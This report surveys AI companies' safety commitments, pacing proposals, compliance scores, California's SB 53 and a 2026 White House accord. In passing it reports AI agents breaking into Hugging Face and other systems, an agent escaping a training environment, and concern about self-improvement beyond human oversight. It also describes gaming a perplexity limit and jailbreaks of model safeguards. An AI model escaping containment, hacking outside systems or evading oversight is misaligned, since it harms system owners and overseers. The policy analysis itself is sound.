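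Dario Amodei was more definite in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two developments had convinced him that companies must slow the improvement of their models. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

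Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei specified that *pacing* does not mean halting training.

He also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Now, he thought, even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Anthropic had its promise to pause in place during the years when a pause would have achieved least, and withdrew it about seven months before he declared slowing down necessary.

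In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, which may show either that the leaders had come to agree or that the plan did not yet require much of them.

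*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is all that remains of Anthropic's general promise in 2023 to stop if its safeguards were not ready. It is far weaker because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and no test result would oblige them to stop.

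OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

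The proposals differ most in how much they leave open.

| Proposal | What would trigger a delay | Measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A highly capable model, finished or imminent, with clear evidence either of a lead or of strong safety at every rival | Two years of AI progress in one | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's call, June | An agreement among leading developers in several countries | None specified | A verification system, not yet designed |
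| Anthropic's pacing proposals, September to December | AI improving itself beyond human oversight | Several, including how much AI research AI performs | Embedded evaluators such as METR |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | People losing the ability to monitor models | Perplexity, with other measurements | None named |

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's preferred measure, *perplexity*, describes how badly a model predicts text. During *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a model guesses the next word or fragment of a word. The model's *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. A limit would therefore forbid developers from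 training a model whose perplexity fell below an agreed number.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure the week before and published the company's figures. This gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. The measure has the advantage of being a single number that developers already track. It also avoids part of Anthropic's difficulty with thresholds, since nobody has to decide whether a model "significantly helps" anyone.

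The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version in which companies would train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show that a company could cheat by training an excellent model never to produce the letter Z. If a Z appeared in the test, the model would have given it a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would look hopeless. An inspector would catch that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

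Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped their companies from using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, AI capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without the limit. The group still favours the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

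Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wrote that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

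Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore have treated them as equals. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested other things to measure: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements are closer to the danger Kaplan describes, but they are harder to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check them without access to internal records.

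Anthropic has given METR such access but limited what the public learns from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, particularly for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it means everyone else still has to rely on METR's word.

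### What one company's pause could achieve

The case against pausing alone is that the company would lose money, staff and influence as rivals overtook it, and developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would have looked deluded if it had paused in the political climate of early 2026. He thinks a leader may do more good by offering its rivals a draw while it is still ahead.

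The time gained from a pause depends mostly on the pausing company's lead. If a company six months ahead of its nearest rival stops, the best model in the world stays roughly the same until the rival catches up, so everyone gains up to six months. If the two companies are level, the pause gains almost no time. The first of Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay follows this logic, because it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

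But this calculation leaves out two benefits of pausing. A company that does not build a dangerous model cannot lose control of it or have it stolen, whatever its rivals do. A pause by a leading company may also slow the others, because being ahead, as Amodei accepts, "also accelerates the field".

Anthropic's wider strategy also depends on the idea that one company can change how others behave. Amodei calls this a *race to the top*. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its competitors soon take an interest in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. A company gives up much less by publishing a document than by stopping work, so a pause might not spread in the same way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that competitors also copy the race itself,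 and he considers Anthropic's version of "the top" badly inadequate.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Constantin reports that OpenAI also described a September pause, which followed an agent's escape from a training environment, as having come "at a real competitive cost". The company remained among the leaders, so a developer can survive a pause of weeks. Anthropic did not pause in response to the first one, which offers some support for the view that one developer's pause does not by itself lead others to pause. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, he cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason, but not OpenAI's decision to pause.

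None of this shows that a company could survive the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Anthropic had good reason not to bind itself to that regardless of what others did, but much weaker reason to give up shorter, more limited promises. It could, for instance, have promised to stop for up to three months whenever an outside evaluator found that its safeguards had fallen behind its models, and to explain publicly if it then resumed without fixing them. A rival could gain at most three months from that, and Anthropic had already kept Mythos-class models from the general public for two months.

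## Joint pledges to governments and how well they were kept

Before the White House Accord of September 2026, the two main sets of pledges that AI developers made jointly to governments were eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and eight more to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets were voluntary, with no penalties for breaking them. Companies most often kept promises to join a shared body or to publish information about their products. There is much less public evidence that they kept promises to protect their models from theft or to test for the full list of dangers.

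### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The last column of this table gives their average score on each commitment.

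| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers, including weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 53% |
| Model weight security | To limit access to the weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | 17% |
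| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | To mark AI-made sound and images, and build tools that recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To advance safety research and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate workers and the public | 35% |

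The July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a literal reading a company that always trailed the leaders had no duties. When the second group signed, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, including newcomers such as xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the eight commitments under three outcomes.

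The first outcome, managing risk, covers five of the commitments. Companies promised to assess their leading models before release and throughout their use, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, decide in advance what to do if they could not, and keep improving these methods. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. For the second outcome, accountability, they promised to assign responsibility and resources internally. For the third, transparency, they promised to publish how they were carrying out the pledge and explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risk.

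The Seoul pledge was the more demanding of the two because it contained a joint version of the pause commitment. It also committed the companies to publishing their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

### The evidence on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

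In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

On one of the three weight-security indicators, a company could score zero because its public statements were not specific enough. The companies had promised to limit access to their weights to "those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it had said publicly that it restricted access to the weights in particular; limits on access to code or data did not count. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the point. Anthropic did not, because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights.

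Yet on a related indicator, the researchers credited Anthropic with protecting its weights by introducing controls that require two people to act together. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have let every employee open the weights, and its zero probably reflects how it worded a document.

Scores based on disclosure can understate what companies do, especially in security. Companies had promised to publish information only under the public reporting commitment, and a detailed account of a company's defences might help a thief. The 17 percent is therefore weak evidence that most companies left their models unprotected, though it is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one of the 16 companies, so some companies could evidently have disclosed more.

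The same method can also overstate conduct. Anthropic got full marks for provenance because it made no models that produce sound or images, and other companies got points by default for the same reason. Leaving out the provenance commitment lowers the average to about 46 percent across the other 26 indicators. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

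A company could earn a point by describing a safeguard that did not work. Anthropic's published policy described its biological filters throughout the eleven months when they were off for its contractors.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, gives examples of how little a company could do and still comply. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important flaws a language model can have. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign that a model can copy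 itself.

Of the main studies of these pledges, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises, or at least whether they showed that they had. It does not measure whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69 percent and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 45 percent, but the researchers suspect that the first group's usual business practices already fit the commitments better.

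### What the safety frameworks contain

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. In February 2025, just after the deadline, the Midas Project found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's December 2025 list of twelve published frameworks includes ten from the original 16 signatories and two from companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia.

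*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what those twelve frameworks commit the companies to do. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

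Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its competitors. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods, but reaching 54 percent would require only measures that at least one AI company has already adopted.

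| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. None reached 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most also left themselves discretion over major decisions, including whether to pause development.

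At Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Most of those that published a framework could claim to have done so, but in many cases an outsider would struggle to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

This study measures the content of promises and does not assess whether anyone kept them. Stelling and colleagues caution that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company's documents may not match its practice. The criteria come largely from earlier work by SaferAI's own staff, so other specialists might have weighted them differently. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

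### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do as well as what they write. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in up to six areas, which together covered 37 indicators. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas. Three of the six areas appear here beside the overall grade.

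| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

*Existential safety* refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers thought even the leading companies had no explicit strategy for doing so.

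These grades are expert judgements of conduct, so they depend on who the experts are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about these risks would probably have given every company a higher grade, so the ranking is more informative than the letter grades. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it or judge how well they protect their model weights. Its evidence also predates the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its filters.

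Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later neither had published a safety framework. These are among the clearest broken promises in the record, because the companies had agreed to produce a document by a certain date. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since Meta had also released open models and had published a framework by then.

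Anthropic's very different marks in the three studies are compatible. The company documented most of what it promised the White House, wrote a framework that was thin by the standards of older industries but better than its competitors', and only moderately impressed a demanding panel.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline only in a formal sense. The draft framework that xAI (2025) published on 10 February covered future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on any model that the company was selling or building. xAI said it would release an updated version within three months.

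xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for finishing its framework (Çelebi 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it launched Grok 4, its new leading model, without a finished framework or a safety report (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Its fuller framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after that deadline and about six months after the one set at Seoul.

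The delay mattered because xAI released a major model, Grok 4, during it. If the August framework had appeared on time, outsiders could have compared Grok 4 with the framework's numerical limits. These included a limit on dishonesty, which xAI declined to apply to a coding model a week after publishing the framework. Still, because there was a deadline, the Midas Project could point out that xAI had missed it, and xAI did eventually publish a framework with measurable limits.

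### Google and the Deep Think update

Google has faced two disputes about when it tested and reported on new models. In one, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a *model card*, its equivalent of a system card. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still published no card. OpenAI had likewise released its deep research tool weeks before publishing the system card. The White House commitments required reports on major new models but set no deadline, so it was hard to call a late report a breach.

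British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. According to Fortune, they complained that the model card was minimal when it came and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in testing. The company replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. However, Google has said it shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so those tests could not have influenced the decision to launch it.

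The second dispute concerned Deep Think, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional setting that helps the model solve complex problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), then in force, required the company to reassess risk if a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

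The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations of the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for seven days the only published risk evaluation was of Gemini 3 Pro.

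The scores support her inference. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model scored 77.1 percent on the same reasoning test in its ordinary high-effort setting, so most of the improvement probably came from the model rather than Deep Think. Google's first answer may have been loosely true, since the card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

Google may still have done the testing it promised. The February card reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think, which found that the model had reached none of Google's critical levels. The framework required an assessment but set no date for publishing it, and it let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. If Google finished the evaluation before 12 February, it kept its promise to test and was only slow to disclose the results. The card does not give the test dates, so outsiders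 cannot tell whether Google kept its promise.

The results undermine Google's first answer. The new model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. On a set of AI research tasks where a human reference solution scores 1, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27. The new model also almost always passed three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, which no earlier model had passed consistently. If this was the model behind Deep Think, the old evaluations no longer described Deep Think's abilities.

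Two months later the company narrowed the rule. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a large improvement now triggers a full assessment only if Google also believes that it could materially undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had given that possibility only as the reason for the rule. The new version does add a routine check for material changes in a model's abilities after its later stages of training. But Google now has more room to decide that a change does not matter, and its first answer to the Midas Project would have been easier to defend under this wording.

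### Which promises companies kept

Public reporting is the White House commitment on which companies can be compared most fairly, because a company that discloses nothing has not kept a promise to disclose. All 16 companies described what their models could do and 15 listed prohibited uses, but only five published evaluations of severe dangers. Companies would have had commercial or legal reasons to publish the first two kinds of information without any pledge, whereas safety evaluations can make a product look worse.

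On information sharing, every company joined the government's consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The companies did well on provenance. Even the eight that made sound or images averaged about 84 percent, perhaps partly because a technical standard already existed and most of them helped run it.

The companies did worst on promises about work the public can't directly observe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. Some of the others may have done this work without publishing it, so the gap between their record on these promises and on more easily checked ones is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

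The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous is the hardest to assess, because each company chooses its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all signed at Seoul, had each weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. The companies can still argue that they are complying, because they have rewritten the thresholds they promised to respect.

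## Laws, government orders and outside auditors

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. Each company decides most of what its framework contains. Anthropic's framework for California is separate from its voluntary policy, and critics consider it much weaker. A US government order had a far more drastic effect than any such fine, leading Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in June 2026, three days after launch. In the autumn, six companies promised to hire outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices.

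### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful models, in 2024. He then convened a working group, and the legislature passed a gentler law, SB 53, in 2025. Under SB 1047, the state's Attorney General could have sued over any violation, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. SB 53 requires developers to commit to their own plans and penalizes only a short list of failures. Before passing SB 53, legislators also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis of the bill.

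Summaries by the law firm Latham & Watkins and by National Law Review give a large developer's main duties:

- It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which also covers the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models.
- It must publish reports on its models' abilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards.
- It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
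- Every three months, it must send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

The last duty matters for models like Anthropic's Model 2, which have no customers. However, the summaries go to the state, so the public may learn little from them. Companies must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company, and employees can sue if they are punished for speaking up.

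California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last condition gave legal force to promises that companies had previously made voluntarily. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

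New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice imposes similar duties on its signatories, as Gallagher notes.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
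| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the European code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording and blank sections for companies that want to follow the code.

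The best-known allegation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. Only the Attorney General can take OpenAI to court over this. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, cites no enforcement action in her later review of broken commitments at four companies. She argues that the new laws created accountability on paper "but no mechanism to check it". Her review is weak evidence about what the state has done, because an investigation could be under way without the public knowing. But SB 53 does not require independent verification that a company follows its framework, so the Attorney General would depend heavily on whistleblowers, critics and the company's own documents to learn of a breach.

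### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic said the policy would describe what the company thinks best practice should be as AI changes, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

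| | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Voluntary policy at that time | Voluntary policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and automated AI research |
| Response to a dangerous model | Risk tiers and a description of Anthropic's approach to safeguards | Specified safeguards, and a pause if they were not ready | A plan for each danger, with a duty to delay in two narrow situations |
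| Consequence of a breach | The state can seek a penalty | Damage to Anthropic's reputation | Damage to Anthropic's reputation |

The compliance framework is broader in that it covers hacking, for which the voluntary policy has never had a threshold. Gallagher objects that it commits Anthropic to very little on any of these dangers. She calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. As a result, Anthropic is legally bound to a vague framework rather than to the detailed promises in its voluntary policy.

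Her criticism gained force eight weeks after the law took effect, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In December, the company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The withdrawal did not contradict this statement, which referred to transparency practices such as publishing a framework, and Anthropic made the withdrawal openly. Still, the law did not apply to Anthropic's most important promise, because the company had left it in the voluntary document.

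Anthropic's explanation for having two documents is reasonable up to a point. A company may hesitate to try stricter rules if any mistake in following them could be illegal. In 2024, Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a binding framework under SB 53, the delay could have counted as a violation, though presumably a minor one.

Anthropic's biological filters failed on contractors' platforms, and the gap lasted into the first months of the new law. This failure shows what the public loses under this arrangement. If the voluntary policy had been the binding one, the state would have had a plausible case, because Anthropic had not met that policy's conditions for exempting people from the filters. Under the compliance framework, the case depends on how firmly Anthropic promised such controls, and if Gallagher is right, it promised none in particular.

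### Does legal force make promises vaguer or firmer?

If a state can punish a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is consistent with this incentive, and OpenAI's behavior may be too. In February 2026, critics used the specific wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to accuse the company of breaking the law, and in May it published a separate document for regulators. But OpenAI could have published that document just to explain its practices in the terms that California and the EU use.

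California's fines alone probably do not explain such caution. Gallagher argues that $1 million per violation does little to deter these companies, and she cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about half an hour. European fines are a more serious concern, since 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover would be $600 million. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents and worry investors, even if the fine were small.

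Legal force makes some promises harder to abandon, especially basic ones about publishing information. When xAI missed its own deadline for a finished framework in 2025, the main consequence was criticism. In California, a large developer can now face a penalty for failing to publish a framework or for concealing a serious incident.

Specific safety promises have less protection. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have put its promise to pause in the compliance framework in December and lawfully removed it in February. The law would have required the company to honour the promise only while it was in the framework. This makes it harder for a company to exempt one model without admitting that it has changed its rules, but the company can still revise them before a release.

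The evidence so far suggests that the laws have made companies more likely to publish frameworks and less likely to put specific promises in them. Only a few companies have faced the choice, and Anthropic is the clearest case. A law could keep frameworks specific by spelling out what they must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards.

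Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but she does not think the companies should either. She cites American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which governments would choose the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to develop ways of achieving them.

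### The order that suspended Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it an *is-informed letter*, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

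Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

According to Anthropic's account, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were apparently worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the problem justified such a severe response.

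The suspension ended in stages. By 30 June, the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. By 7 August, Anthropic was loosening Fable 5's biology filters for ordinary users, so the model was back in general use less than two months after the order.

No commitment by Anthropic required this withdrawal, and SB 53 provides fines for breaking a framework but no power to recall a model. The order also fit the reported problem poorly, since an American could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could. It worked as a safety measure mainly because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the government had stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model, which raised doubts about its authority.

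The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the administration has in effect begun to license advanced models. It traces the policy to April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview posed serious cyber risks. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish it.

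If the institute is right, Anthropic's warning about one model helped bring about government control over the next. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to say less about their models' dangers. OpenAI has shown no sign of drawing this conclusion, since it published its worrying finding about Astra in August, though by then the Hugging Face break-in had given it other reasons to be open.

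### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy leading models:

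1. Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a similar check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

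The companies also agreed to prevent their models from breaking into other systems, which several models had done that summer. The 2023 White House pledges included testing of models by outside experts, and the new Accord adds outside review of the company's controls. That review is useful because OpenAI's monitoring had missed some training runs before the Hugging Face break-in, and a test of the finished model might not have revealed that.

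The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, another internal team would help only if it could overrule managers or take its concerns directly to the board.

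The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

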